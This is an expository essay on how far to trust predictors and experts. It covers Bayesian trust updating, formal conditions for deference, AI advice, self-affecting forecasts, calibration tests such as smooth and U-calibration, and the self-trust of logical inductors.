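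A further objection is that the results depend on the initial level of trust. This dependence fades when outcomes are available. If one farmer starts with counts of 1 hit and 1 miss and another with 8 hits and 2 misses, their trust is 0.50 and 0.65 after the predictor gets 5 of 10 forecasts right. After 500 of 1,000, both are at 0.50. In the mixture model, a learner whose trust starts at 0.05 reaches 0.50 after only five successful forecasts, if the predictor gave each event a 90% chance and the learner's own estimate was 50%.

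If learners never find out whether a source's reports were right, their starting trust can matter permanently. Suppose two learners with no opinion about the barn hear the surveyor report rot ten times, one starting with a trust of 0.67 and the other with 0.33. Even with the full calculation, the first ends up 92% sure that the beams are rotten and the second 92% sure that they are sound. A learner who starts at exactly 0.50 with a flat Beta curve learns nothing from the reports. Hahn and colleagues defend starting above one half by arguing that people would not bother to communicate if others were not right more often than wrong. That is reasonable for people in general, but not for a particular source with a motive to mislead. A few reports on questions whose answers the learner can check would be a better guide to how far to trust that source.

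Defenders of outright belief want to avoid effort, but little is required here, since Beta updating needs two numbers for each source and the mixture model only one. More numbers are needed when reliability varies by subject. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* keeps a separate Beta curve for each pair of agent and object, so that a hundred true reports cannot hide one lie. Each new pair starts from the overall trust in that agent, which reduces the evidence needed.

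The full calculation is harder when sources talk to one another, because the learner would have to trace how each opinion influenced the rest. For this reason, Hahn and colleagues let their simulated learners treat all sources as independent. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* shows that when sources do not influence one another, the exact answer depends only on the starting probabilities, each source's past record and the number of distinct observations it has reported for each answer. The arithmetic is then easy, but the learner still has to find out which messages come from the same observation.

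## Deferring to a predictor without copying it

Learners often believe that a predictor knows better than they do, even when they cannot quantify its reliability. Philosophers call such a predictor an expert and disagree about what deferring to one requires. The simplest answer is that the learner should adopt the expert's probability. For some experts, doing so leads to a contradiction, and a learner can have good reason to let an expert decide while assigning a different probability.

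### Experts who doubt their own expertise

Write π for the learner's credences and P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. Philosophers call the rule of adopting the expert's probability Reflection:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q).

The vertical bar means "supposing that", q is any claim, and ρ (rho) is any set of credences the expert might have. If the farmer learned all of a forecaster's credences, including 70% for rain, the farmer would become 70% sure of rain.

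Suppose that one of two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, has better information about tomorrow, and "the expert" means whichever one does. The farmer thinks each is equally likely to be the expert. Ruth is 90% sure that she is the expert, and Omar is 80% sure that he is. Reflection requires the farmer to be 90% sure that Ruth is the expert, on the supposition that the expert's credences are Ruth's. But that supposition already implies that Ruth is the expert, so the farmer must be 100% sure.

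In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such experts modest, because they are not certain that their own opinions are the expert ones. No learner can satisfy Reflection while thinking the expert might be modest. Yet the farmer has good reason to defer here. Whichever forecaster is the expert, that forecaster's opinion about who the expert is will be closer to the truth than the farmer's 50%.

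A popular repair, New Reflection, lets the expert take the supposition into account as well:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ).

If Ruth learned that she was the expert, she too would be certain of it, so the contradiction disappears. But New Reflection also permits deference to someone the learner knows to be wrong. Suppose Ruth is 80% sure that Omar is the expert, and Omar is 80% sure that Ruth is. Whichever of them is the expert gives the truth a probability of only 20%. The farmer can bet on which of them is the expert, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Choosing alone, the farmer expects to break even. If the farmer lets the expert choose, the expert bets on the other person and the farmer is certain to lose 1. The farmer still satisfies New Reflection, because it restricts only what the expert would think after learning that they were the expert, not what the expert thinks now.

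### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference through decisions, using a condition they call Value. A learner defers to an expert if, for every possible decision, the learner expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's credences settle it as by choosing alone. The gains and losses are the learner's own, and the learner agrees to this before finding out what the expert thinks.

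The first version of Ruth and Omar satisfies Value, but the second does not. In the first version, the farmer is 50% confident that Ruth is the expert and expects the expert's credence to average 55%, halfway between Ruth's 90% and Omar's 20%. A learner can therefore defer to the expert without matching even the expert's average opinion.

Value is hard to check directly because it covers every decision, so Dorst and colleagues looked for an equivalent condition on credences. They considered three, all with "Trust" in their names, though here the word means a relation between two sets of credences and not an estimate of reliability. Simple Trust requires, for every claim q and every number t,

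π(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t.

For example, supposing that the expert is at least 80% sure of rain, the learner must be at least 80% sure too. A modest expert may not know that the expert is at least 80% sure, but learning this should normally raise the expert's credence in rain if it changes it at all. The inequality can therefore hold where Reflection's exact equality fails. Simple Trust also rules out the second version of Ruth and Omar. Supposing that the expert is at least 80% sure that Ruth is the expert, the expert must be Omar, so the farmer's credence that Ruth is the expert, on that supposition, is zero.

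Simple Trust has to hold at every value of the threshold t, including 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, so no single number decides whether the learner should defer. A hard cut-off on trust would instead compare the predictor with one number, such as 0.8.

The second condition, Trust, extends the first to credences that depend on a further claim p:

π(q | p and P(q | p) ≥ t) ≥ t.

The third, Total Trust, replaces claims with quantities. Let X be any number that depends on how things turn out, such as millimetres of rain or the profit from a day's mowing. Write E_π(X) for the learner's estimate of X (its average over the possibilities, weighted by probability) and E(X) for the expert's. Total Trust requires, for every X and every t,

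E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

A claim is a special case, where X is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Applying the condition to −X gives the matching rule for low estimates. Logical inductors, which are programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, have a self-trust theorem with a similar form.

### A bet that plain Trust misses

Dorst had conjectured that Trust was equivalent to Value. Two of his co-authors, Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, used a computer to find a counterexample with three possibilities. Here it is as a weather forecast, with a bet that pays 29 if it rains, costs 3 if it is cloudy and costs 13 if it is sunny.

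| Tomorrow's weather | Farmer's credence | Expert's credences in that case (rain, cloud, sun) | Result of the bet | Expert's estimate of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 17% | 45%, 10%, 45% | +29 | +6.90 |
| Cloud | 56% | 15%, 70%, 15% | −3 | +0.30 |
| Sun | 27% | 30%, 10%, 60% | −13 | +0.60 |

The farmer satisfies Trust. For example, the expert is always at least 15% sure of rain, and the farmer is 17% sure. If the expert is at least 30% sure of rain, the farmer can rule out cloud and becomes 39% sure. But the expert would take the bet in all three cases, while the farmer expects to lose 0.26 on it, so the farmer should not let this expert decide.

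The farmer's estimates violate Total Trust. The farmer already knows that the expert's estimate of the bet is at least 0.30, so supposing it changes nothing, and the farmer's own estimate stays at −0.26 rather than rising to at least 0.30. The farmer and the expert disagree about a particular mixture of the three possibilities. Any average of the expert's possible forecasts that puts cloud at 56% puts rain at 18.5% or more, above the farmer's 17%. Conditions on single claims do not reveal this disagreement, even with further suppositions added.

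### Why Total Trust and Value are equivalent

Dorst and colleagues prove that a learner satisfies Total Trust exactly when the learner satisfies Value. One half of the proof uses any failure of Total Trust to construct a decision that the learner would rather not leave to the expert. Suppose that for some X and t, the learner's estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is a, where a is less than t. The choice is between X and a fixed sum s, which is below t but above both a and the highest estimate under t that the expert might have. The expert then picks X exactly when the expert's estimate is at least t. In those cases the learner expects only a, which is less than s, and in all other cases the learner receives s. The learner therefore expects to do better by taking s every time than by letting the expert choose, so Value fails.

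The other half starts with a learner who satisfies Total Trust but expects some fixed option to beat letting the expert decide. An option's advantage is its result minus the result of letting the expert decide. If the expert were certain to expect an advantage of zero or less from that option, Total Trust would require the learner to agree. So the expert has at least one possible opinion on which the option's expected advantage is positive. Let M be the largest expected advantage across all the expert's possible opinions and all the options, and let O be the option that has it. M is then positive. Leaving ties aside, whenever the expert recommends a different option, the expert expects more from that option than from O, so the expert's estimate of O's advantage is below M. The estimate therefore reaches M only when the expert recommends O, and then letting the expert decide means getting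 O, so O's advantage is zero. Given that the expert's estimate is at least M, the learner's estimate is therefore zero, but Total Trust requires it to be at least M.

Dorst and colleagues also work out which experts can deserve this deference. Each candidate's credences must be a weighted average of the other candidates' credences and the credences that candidate would have after learning that they are the expert. In the first version of the example, Ruth's 90% credence that she is the expert meets this condition because it lies between Omar's 20% and the 100% she would have if told. In the second version, her 20% fails because it lies outside the range from Omar's 80% to 100%. The learner's own credences must also be a weighted average of the candidates' credences, a condition that the farmer with the weather bet fails.

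A learner totally trusts an expert about a quantity exactly when the learner expects the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as their own on every proper measure. A measure is proper if people expect their own honest estimate to score best on it. Expecting the expert to do better on one such measure is not enough. In one of the paper's examples, the learner expects the expert to have a smaller squared error on every claim, but becomes only 80% sure of something on hearing that the expert is 90% sure of it. A predictor with a better average score is therefore not necessarily the better guide for every decision.

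### Alice says 75%

Most experts deserve deference only on some questions. *Local Trust*, an online essay based on this research, gives the example of a national weather service, whose forecasts are a good reason to carry an umbrella but whose opinion on share prices in ten years would be worth ignoring. If an expert has no doubts about their own expertise, Total Trust amounts to Reflection when it covers every question, but not when it covers only one.

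The essay's main example is a forecaster named Alice, who is always 100%, 75%, 25% or 0% sure of rain. The learner is 40% sure of rain before hearing her forecast. The learner becomes 75% sure on hearing that Alice is at least 75% sure, but only 70% sure on hearing that she is exactly 75% sure. These figures fit the following expectations for a hundred evenings.

| Alice's credence in rain | Evenings | Followed by rain | Learner's credence after hearing her |
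|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 25% | 52 | 13 | 25% |
| 0% | 12 | 0 | 0% |

Suppose the learner can take an action each day that gains 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it stays dry, so the action is worth taking only when rain is more than 72% likely. A learner who decides alone puts the chance of rain at 40% every day, so it never acts and gains nothing. Alice would act on the 36 days when she is at least 75% sure of rain. It rains on 27 of them, so she would gain 108 in total. The learner therefore prefers her decisions to its own, and the same comparison holds at any other stakes. But a learner who hears her forecasts first and corrects her 75% forecasts to 70% acts only on the six days when she is certain, and gains 168.

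Alice's overconfidence does not undermine the arrangement, because an action with a cut-off of 72% groups her 75% forecasts with her 100% forecasts, and it rains on exactly three quarters of those days taken together. A bet that counted only on days when she said exactly 75% would separate the two kinds of day. Alice would accept it at the same stakes, but the learner would expect to lose 60 over the 30 days. That bet's result depends on Alice's forecast as well as on the rain, so deferring to her only about rain does not cover it.

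A learner can run a similar test on a real record by checking all forecasts at or above each level, then all those at or below it. The farmer's record of a hundred forecasts, in which "30%" meant 20%, passes this test. Rain followed 23 of the 30 forecasts of 70% or more, 29 of the 60 forecasts of 30% or more, and 10 of the 70 forecasts of 30% or less. The error at 30% is a reason for the farmer to correct that forecast, but not to stop preferring decisions based on the forecasts to those based on a constant estimate of 33%.

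With a hard cut-off on trust, the learner can only copy a forecast or ignore it. Copying Alice's forecasts is better than ignoring them, but correcting them is better still. The mixture model, which averages the forecast and the learner's own credence, also could not reproduce these responses with one fixed weight, because the weight that turns her 75% into 70% would turn her 100% into only 91%.

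### Do an expert's reasons replace one's own?

Philosophers have a related debate about what the learner should do with their own reasons. Linda Zagzebski defends the preemption view, on which an authority's judgement replaces the learner's other reasons for or against a claim. Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and others defend the total evidence view, on which the learner weighs the judgement together with their other reasons.

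The best argument for preemption, from Joseph Raz's work on authority, is based on track records. Suppose the forecaster is right about rain on 90% of days and the farmer on 70%, with independent errors. They disagree on 34 days out of 100, and the forecaster is right on 27 of those. If the farmer always sides with the forecaster, the farmer is right on 90% of days. Overruling the forecaster on a random half of the disagreements lowers that to 80%, so giving one's own opinion some weight seems only to add mistakes.

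Lackey replies that the farmer could overrule the forecaster only when certain that the forecaster is wrong. Arnon Keren suggests suspending judgement in some disagreements. Both proposals need a way to identify the disagreements they apply to. Defenders of preemption can answer that a farmer who could identify the forecaster's mistakes would be the better judge of those cases, so the forecaster would not be an authority on them.

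Alice's case shows that this answer is incomplete. The learner has no better information about the rain than Alice does, and would rather use her credences than the unaided 40%. Yet on the evenings when she says 75%, the learner's 70% has a slightly smaller expected squared error (0.2100 against 0.2125), because the learner knows how Alice errs. A defender of preemption could reply that Alice's judgement replaces only the learner's reasons about the weather, not the learner's evidence about Alice. This reply keeps preemption but gives up the claim that the learner should end with the authority's credence.

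New evidence is another exception. Suppose the forecaster gives rain a 30% chance, and the farmer later sees a storm cloud that would have raised the forecast to 60%. The farmer should then be 60% sure of rain. The philosopher Adam Elga calls this treating the forecaster as a guru, which means adopting the credence the forecaster would have with the extra fact. New Reflection works the same way, with the expert's own expertise as the extra fact. The method requires the farmer to know roughly how the forecaster would respond to the cloud. If the forecaster has already seen the cloud on radar, the farmer will also count the same evidence twice.

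The strongest case against preemption is a doctor with an excellent record who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. A patient who has set aside all their own reasons has no way to recognize that the advice is absurd. One reply is that the patient can comply with the duty to defer either by following the doctor or by no longer regarding the doctor as an authority on this point. A patient might be 99% sure that the doctor knows best on any medical question, but 99.9999% sure that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient should then drop the first belief and keep the second.

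The reply works, but it concedes that the learner's own reasons always have some influence, even if they usually don't change the outcome. The patient uses their own view of the advice to decide whether to accept the adviser, just as the content of a message can change a learner's trust in its source.

### Weighing by expected accuracy

One can take a middle position by judging the two views only by how accurate the learner can expect to be under each. The learner averages the two credences as in the mixture model, but the weight on the authority's credence, w, is the probability that the authority is better placed than the learner. If the authority is 90% sure of rain and the learner 20%, the learner ends at 69% when w is 0.7, at 86.5% when w is 0.95, and at 90% when w is 1. On this position, preemption is correct only when the learner is certain that the authority is better placed. Otherwise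 the learner's own opinion counts, as the total evidence view requires, though it may count for very little when the authority is a trusted specialist.

The average needs a correction for cases like Alice's, because being sure that a predictor is better than oneself does not determine what to believe after hearing it. The learner expects Alice to be more accurate than the unaided 40% on every proper measure, so w is 1, but the learner should still move to 70%, not 75%.

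Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, gives a practical reason for adopting the expert's number anyway. He imagines someone in London who opens a weather app and learns, to their surprise, that there is a 30% chance of a hurricane on Thursday. Full Bayesian updating would require this person to have already judged how likely the app was to report exactly 30%, and to have done the same for every other expert, claim and number. Real people have not made these judgments, and many have never considered the claim. It is also unclear why someone who knows nothing about predicting hurricanes should let their earlier guess influence the result. Roussos therefore treats the expert's report as a direct constraint on the learner's new credence.

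He acknowledges that this treats the expert as calibrated, which real experts are not. He replies that people usually do not know in which direction an expert errs, so they cannot correct for the error, and they can still expect to do better with the expert's number than with their own.

That defence also shows when to stop copying. The Londoner knows that hurricanes do not normally reach the city, but the forecasters know it too, so lowering the 30% for that reason would count the same fact twice. A record showing that events the app gave a 30% chance happened only 10% of the time would justify lowering it, because the record would give the size and direction of the error. Roussos also accepts that his approach cannot resolve disagreements between experts, since a learner cannot adopt two numbers at once. Copying also leaves out the extra support that independent forecasters give each other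 when they agree.

### Deference to AI systems

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the total evidence view to advice from AI systems. Lange argues that some of these systems, such as programs that detect disease in medical scans, can be epistemic authorities because they are more reliable than their users. If so, the track-record argument seems to support replacing the user's reasons with the system's output.

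Lange objects that the usual arguments against preemption become stronger with AI. Users who know that a system performs well may assume that it has already considered everything they know. A system that also selects what its users read can make its own mistakes harder to notice. And a doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an unexplained output gives up their reasons without gaining new ones. Lange adds that such systems do not show hesitation or self-doubt as human experts do. That is too general, since the language model that He and colleagues trained could decline to answer.

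He proposes that users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has relevant evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Suppose a program marks a shadow on a scan as a probable tumour, but the doctor knows the patient once had an operation there that could have left a scar. Under the fourth condition, the doctor should not simply accept the result. Lange suggests either giving the system this information and asking again, which resembles Elga's method, or weighing the doctor's reason against the output.

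Because users have to watch for these situations, Lange expects the rule to keep experts' skills from fading, and he thinks it provides a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral arguments. He offers no experimental evidence that people would watch as the rule requires. He thinks few current systems meet the conditions for authority, which include sustained accuracy in their field and ongoing checks of their reliability.

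The four conditions are a useful checklist, but they are less graded than the view behind them. Lange defines the system's output as a reason to combine with the user's own, yet his rule is mostly about whether to defer, not how much weight to give the output once a condition applies. In the doctor's case, the scar might lower the probability of a tumour from 90% to 85% or to 30%, depending on how often such scars produce similar shadows. A doctor following the checklist would look again, but would need evidence about scars and about the program's errors to work out the new probability.

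## Forecasts that depend on whether they are trusted

Some forecasts change the events they describe. An election poll can sway voters, and a forecast of heavy traffic can keep drivers at home and leave the road clear. Other forecasts have no such effect. A program's reading of a scan does not change whether the patient has a tumour, and a farmer who covers the hay because of a forecast does not change whether it rains.

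Suppose a river is rising towards a town, and a forecaster announces the probability of serious damage. The actual probability is 0.9 if the residents ignore the forecast, and 0.2 if they all heed it and build up the flood wall. Everyone heeds the forecast exactly when the announced probability is 0.5 or more.

No forecast is then correct, even if the forecaster knows everything about the river and the town. Any forecast of 0.5 or more lowers the probability of damage to 0.2, and any lower forecast leaves it at 0.9.

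Now suppose that the share of residents who heed a forecast c is c itself, and that each extra helper lowers the risk equally. The probability of damage is then 0.9 − 0.7c, and a forecast is correct if

c = 0.9 − 0.7c,

which gives c = 0.9/1.7, or about 0.53. The residents need not be hesitant people for this to work. Each household can have a hard cut-off of its own, as long as the cut-offs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Households that all heed the forecast at random, with probability c, produce the same result on average.

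A correct forecast of this kind is a fixed point, meaning that it is still correct after people respond to it. If g(c) is the probability of damage after a forecast of c, the difference g(c) − c cannot be negative at c = 0 or positive at c = 1. When g is continuous, the difference must be zero for some c from 0 to 1, and that c is a correct forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once. With the shared cut-off, the difference jumps from 0.4 just below c = 0.5 to −0.3 at c = 0.5, skipping zero.

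A correct forecast is sometimes possible despite a jump. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.2 if its customers stay calm and 0.9 if they all withdraw their money. They withdraw when the forecast probability of failure reaches 0.5. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.9 are then both correct, and the forecaster's choice between them determines how likely the bank is to fail.

A correct forecast is not always the most useful one. In the town with varied cut-offs, the correct forecast leaves a 53% chance of damage, while a false forecast of 100% would reduce it to 20%. The forecaster could avoid this conflict between accuracy and usefulness by announcing two probabilities, 90% if nobody acts and 20% if everybody does, which stay correct whatever people do. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) mentions giving separate forecasts for different responses,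 but warns that people may ignore such a complex message.

### Refitting the forecast

A forecaster who doesn't know how people respond can try to find the correct forecast by refitting, which means announcing a number, observing how often damage follows, and announcing that frequency next time. The examples here assume that the forecaster sees enough floods at each stage to measure the frequency exactly. In the town with varied cut-offs, a first forecast of 0.90 is followed by forecasts of 0.27, 0.71, 0.40, 0.62 and 0.47. Each refit reverses the sign of the error and shrinks it by 30%, so after ten refits the forecast is within about 0.01 of the correct value. In the town with one shared cut-off, the forecasts alternate between 0.9 and 0.2 forever.

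Between these cases, a correct forecast exists because the response is continuous, but whether refitting reaches it depends on how steeply people respond. If the share who heed the forecast rises at a rate m near the correct forecast, each refit multiplies a small error by −0.7m, so the error shrinks only if m is below about 1.43. For a logistic response centred on 0.5, k = 5 gives a rate of 1.24, and refitting settles at 0.53. With k = 10 the rate is 2.48, and the forecasts eventually alternate between 0.22 and 0.86, although 0.52 would be correct.

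If each forecast moves only halfway to the observed frequency, the forecasts for k = 10 settle, running 0.90, 0.56, 0.51, 0.52 and staying there. Half steps cannot help when everyone shares one hard cut-off, because no forecast matches the frequency it leads to. The forecasts then keep alternating between about 0.43 and 0.67.

Trust can oscillate for the same reason. Suppose the forecaster always warns of damage, and the residents judge the warnings by how often damage follows. When they all heed the warnings, damage follows only one time in five, so they lose trust in the forecaster even though the warnings protected them. Góis and colleagues note that successful pandemic forecasts can erode public trust in this way. With a hard cut-off on trust at 0.5, the residents eventually ignore the warnings, suffer damage nine times in ten, regain their trust and start heeding the warnings again.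 If the share who heed the warnings instead equals the current level of trust, trust settles around 0.53, apart from chance variation.

### Why a deterministic forecaster fails the classical test

The town's residents always respond in the same way. Calibration theorists usually consider a harder case, in which someone who wants the forecaster to fail controls the outcome and can change tactics at any time.

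The classical test of calibration groups days by forecast. A day with a 30% forecast has weight 1 in the 30% group and 0 in every other group. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) describes an opponent who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and in every group the forecast differs from the actual frequency of rain by at least that much.

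A deterministic forecaster derives each forecast from the past record by a fixed rule. The opponent can apply the same rule and work out the forecast in advance, so keeping it secret does not help. Perchet (2018), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, credits this impossibility result to Oakes and Dawid.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can pass the classical calibration test even if an opponent chooses the weather, provided the opponent has to choose before seeing the randomly picked forecast. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) explains such results by a single principle, which is to choose each forecast so that its error tends to offset past errors.

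Suppose, for example, that the forecaster announces only multiples of 10%. It has rained on 13 of the 20 days with a 50% forecast, 3 more than forecast, and on 5 of the 10 days with a 60% forecast, 1 fewer than forecast. The sum of the squared gaps is 3² + 1² = 10. The forecaster now picks 50% with probability 1/4 and 60% with probability 3/4, so that the larger gap gets the smaller probability. The expected sum rises to 10.33 if it rains and 10.48 if it stays dry, so the opponent can do little damage either way. But an opponent who saw the pick could make it rain after 50% and keep it dry after 60%, which would raise the expected sum to 11.98.

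As long as the sum grows this slowly, the gaps become small compared with the number of days. The remaining error is about as large as the spacing between forecasts, and the forecaster can reduce it by using a finer scale.

The forecaster in this example knows nothing about the weather. Perchet points out that a meteorologist without information can therefore imitate an expert on this test. Foster and Hart suggest "backcasting" as a better name for the method, since it repairs the past record.

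Randomising also does not help the flood forecaster, because the residents decide what to do after hearing the forecast. Foster and Hart call such forecasts "leaky".

### Continuous weights

The classical test is also very sensitive to tiny differences between forecasts. In an example from Foster and Hart's 2018 paper, the forecast is 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. The forecaster fails badly because the frequencies of rain are 5% and 80%, even though it rained on 90 of the 300 days overall, or 30%.

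Smooth calibration treats nearby forecasts together. When the examiner checks the forecast c, a day with forecast c′ gets a weight that falls gradually with distance, such as

max(0, 1 − |c′ − c| / δ),

where δ (delta) sets how far the check reaches. With δ at 10 percentage points, a day with a 52% forecast has a weight of 0.8 in the check of 50%. The forecaster in the example passes, because the errors at 30.01% and 29.99% cancel out.

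Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic forecaster can pass the smooth test against any opponent. The reason is the same as for the flood forecast. For each possible forecast c, let E(c) be the weighted total of past gaps near c, where a gap is positive if there was more rain than forecast. E is continuous because the weights are. If E is zero somewhere, the forecaster announces that value, and neither rain nor dry weather can make the record there much worse. If E is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 100%, since rain cannot exceed that forecast and the new gap cannot add to the old ones. If E is negative everywhere, the forecaster announces 0%. With on-or-off weights, E could jump from +3 at 50% to −1 at 60% without ever being zero, which is why the forecaster in the earlier example had to randomise between those two forecasts.

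Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced an early version of this idea, weak calibration, in 2004. It requires errors to average out when weighted by any continuous function of the forecast. Foster and Hart show that smooth calibration is essentially equivalent to it, and that the forecaster needs only a limited number of recent days and a finite list of possible forecasts. Their 2021 paper adds continuous calibration, which implies both older properties and has a simpler proof. But the forecaster has to do a harder calculation each day, because finding a fixed point takes more computation than choosing the probabilities for a random forecast.

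Because a deterministic forecaster can pass these tests even if everyone knows the forecast, the results also apply to public warnings. Foster and Hart show that if people respond to forecasts in a fixed and continuous way, most forecasts must be close to a fixed point. In the town with varied cut-offs, the forecaster would therefore mostly announce about 0.53 without learning how the residents respond. This holds even where the response is too steep for simple refitting to work.

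### What a user with a cut-off needs

In the town with one shared cut-off, a forecaster can pass the smooth test and still mislead people. Suppose the forecaster announces 50.01% before four floods in every seven and 49.99% before the other three. Damage follows 20% of the first group and 90% of the second, or exactly 50% overall, so the smooth test finds no error. A shopkeeper who moves her stock upstairs when the forecast is 50% or more will move it when the risk is 20% and leave it when the risk is 90%.

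Three patterns of rain forecasts show the difference between the tests. Each covers 100 days, half of them rainy.

| Forecasts | Classical test | Smooth test | Mistakes by a farmer who covers the hay at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | Passes | Passes | 50 |
| 50.01% before rain, 49.99% before dry days | Fails | Passes | 0 |
| 49.99% before rain, 50.01% before dry days | Fails | Passes | 100 |

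The last pattern arises when Foster and Hart's forecaster alternates between 50.01% and 49.99% to satisfy the smooth test against the opponent who makes it rain when the forecast is below 50%. It always stays dry after a forecast of 50.01%, so a mistake at the farmer's cut-off is as bad as possible. The cut-off looked safe under Chow's rule because the two options are worth nearly the same close to it, but that assumes the probabilities are accurate.

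*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that reflects what such a user needs. A user's regret is how much worse they do by acting on the forecasts than by acting every day on the overall frequency of the event. The U-calibration error is the largest regret of any user whose gains and losses stay within fixed limits. In the last row of the table, the farmer makes 100 mistakes, but would have made only 50 with a constant forecast of 50%.

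Some users can do worse by following a forecaster with a better average score. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, an event happens on half of all days, and a forecaster who only says 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's mean squared error is 0.20, better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. A user bets each day at odds of nine to one. Betting on the event wins 0.9 if it happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, and betting against it reverses these results, so the user's cut-off for betting on the event is a 10% probability. Over 100 days, a user who acts on the constant forecast always bets on the event and gains 40. A user who follows the better-scoring forecaster gains only 30, because ten of the 0% forecasts are wrong and the user loses 0.9 on each.

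Kleinberg and colleagues also show that users with a single cut-off are nearly the hardest to protect. A user may have many options and a different cut-off for each, but no user's regret is more than twice the largest regret among users of a standard type with one cut-off. A forecaster who wants to protect every user can therefore concentrate on those who switch between two actions, whatever their cut-off.

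Classical calibration is enough, because no user's regret can exceed four times the total calibration error, but it is stricter than users need. The forecasts in the second row of the table fail the classical test although the farmer never makes a mistake, and Kleinberg and colleagues use a similar sequence to show that calibration is unnecessary. U-calibration, the weaker goal, is also easier to reach. Over T days, their randomised forecaster keeps the U-calibration error to the order of √T, while the calibration error must in the worst case grow at least as fast as T^0.528. They note that weak, smooth and continuous calibration all fail to capture U-calibration.

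Their guarantee assumes that the outcomes are fixed in advance, so it does not hold when outcomes depend on which side of a user's cut-off the forecast falls. The opponent sees each forecast, makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keeps it dry otherwise. A farmer with a cut-off at 50% is then wrong every day, while some constant forecast would be right at least half the time.

They can avoid this in two ways, one of which is to switch gradually. Foster and Hart argue in their 2021 paper that a user can randomise near the cut-off with little loss. Suppose the farmer covers the hay with a probability that rises in a straight line from 0 at a 40% forecast to 1 at a 60% forecast. In the last row of the table, this farmer makes about 50 mistakes instead of 100, which is no worse than with the constant forecast.

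The other solution requires the town as a whole to respond gradually. The forecaster can then announce 53% before every flood and be calibrated in the classical sense. The shopkeeper can keep her hard cut-off, because her own decision hardly affects the flood.

Calibration also lets users with different cut-offs use the same forecast without first studying the forecaster. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose buyers had learned to order more than an old, uncalibrated model predicted. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced it, the retailer lost money until the buyers stopped ordering extra.

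### Calibeating

That kind of correction can be made into a forecasting method. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) studies forecasters who improve on another forecaster's predictions. To "calibeat" another forecaster is to have an average squared error no larger than theirs would be if each of their forecasts were replaced by how often the event happened after that forecast. The farmer's forecaster, who said 30% when the event happened 20% of the time, had an error of 0.138. Replacing every 30% with 20% would reduce this to 0.135, so calibeating this forecaster requires an error of 0.135 or less.

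The simplest method needs no hindsight. Each time the original forecaster says 30%, the new forecaster announces how often it has rained so far after a 30% forecast. This is Dawid's correction, updated daily. Foster and Hart show that in the long run it works for every user whose losses change gradually with the forecast, but it can fail for users with a cut-off.

In one example, the original forecaster gives the same forecast every day, and the weather alternates between dry and rainy days, starting with a dry one. The new forecaster begins at 50% and then announces the frequency of rain so far, which is 50% before every later dry day and below 50% but approaching it before every rainy day. A farmer who covers the hay whenever the forecast is 50% or more makes the wrong choice every day. The squared error does not reflect this, since it approaches that of a constant 50% forecast.

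A stronger version, complete calibeating, protects the farmer too. The forecasts must be calibrated within every combination of the original forecast and the new one. For example, when the original forecast is 30% and the new one is 20%, it must rain on 20% of those days. Foster and Hart prove that this condition leaves no user with regret in the long run, including users with cut-offs, and that nobody loses by ignoring the original forecaster. Their method picks forecasts at random, so it works only if outcomes do not respond to the random pick. Their deterministic method can still work when its forecasts are published, but its guarantee against the original forecaster covers only users whose losses change gradually.

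### A program that forecasts its own opinion

A predictor can have the same problem without an audience if it makes predictions about itself. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, introduced logical inductors, which are programs that revise their probabilities for mathematical statements every day, including statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The probabilities serve as prices in an imaginary market. A program counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking a limited amount.

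By the self-trust theorem, a logical inductor has roughly Simple Trust in its own later opinions. Its probability today for a claim, given that its probability for that claim next year will be above p, should be at least p.

Taken literally, the rule is false. Let S be the sentence "my future probability for this is below 0.5". If the program's future probability for S is 0.5 or more, S is false. Today's probability for S, conditional on that, should therefore be 0, but the rule with a hard threshold at 0.5 requires it to be at least 0.5. S is true exactly when the forecast for it is below 50%, just as the opponent who controls the rain makes it rain exactly when the forecast for rain is below 50%.

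The theorem avoids the contradiction by replacing the threshold with a continuous weight. The weight w is 0 if the future probability is p or less, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 at p + δ. Let Z equal w if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem then states that

today's estimate of Z ≥ p × today's estimate of w,

apart from an error that vanishes over time.

For S, a logical inductor's probability approaches 0.5. If p = 0.5, δ = 0.1, and the program knows that its future probability will be 0.501, the weight is 0.01. S is false, so the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.005, a violation that disappears as the probability approaches 0.5. A hard threshold would have given the case full weight and produced a violation of 0.5. At p = 0.4, the weight is 1 whether S is true or false, and today's probability of about 0.5 is above 0.4, so there is no violation.

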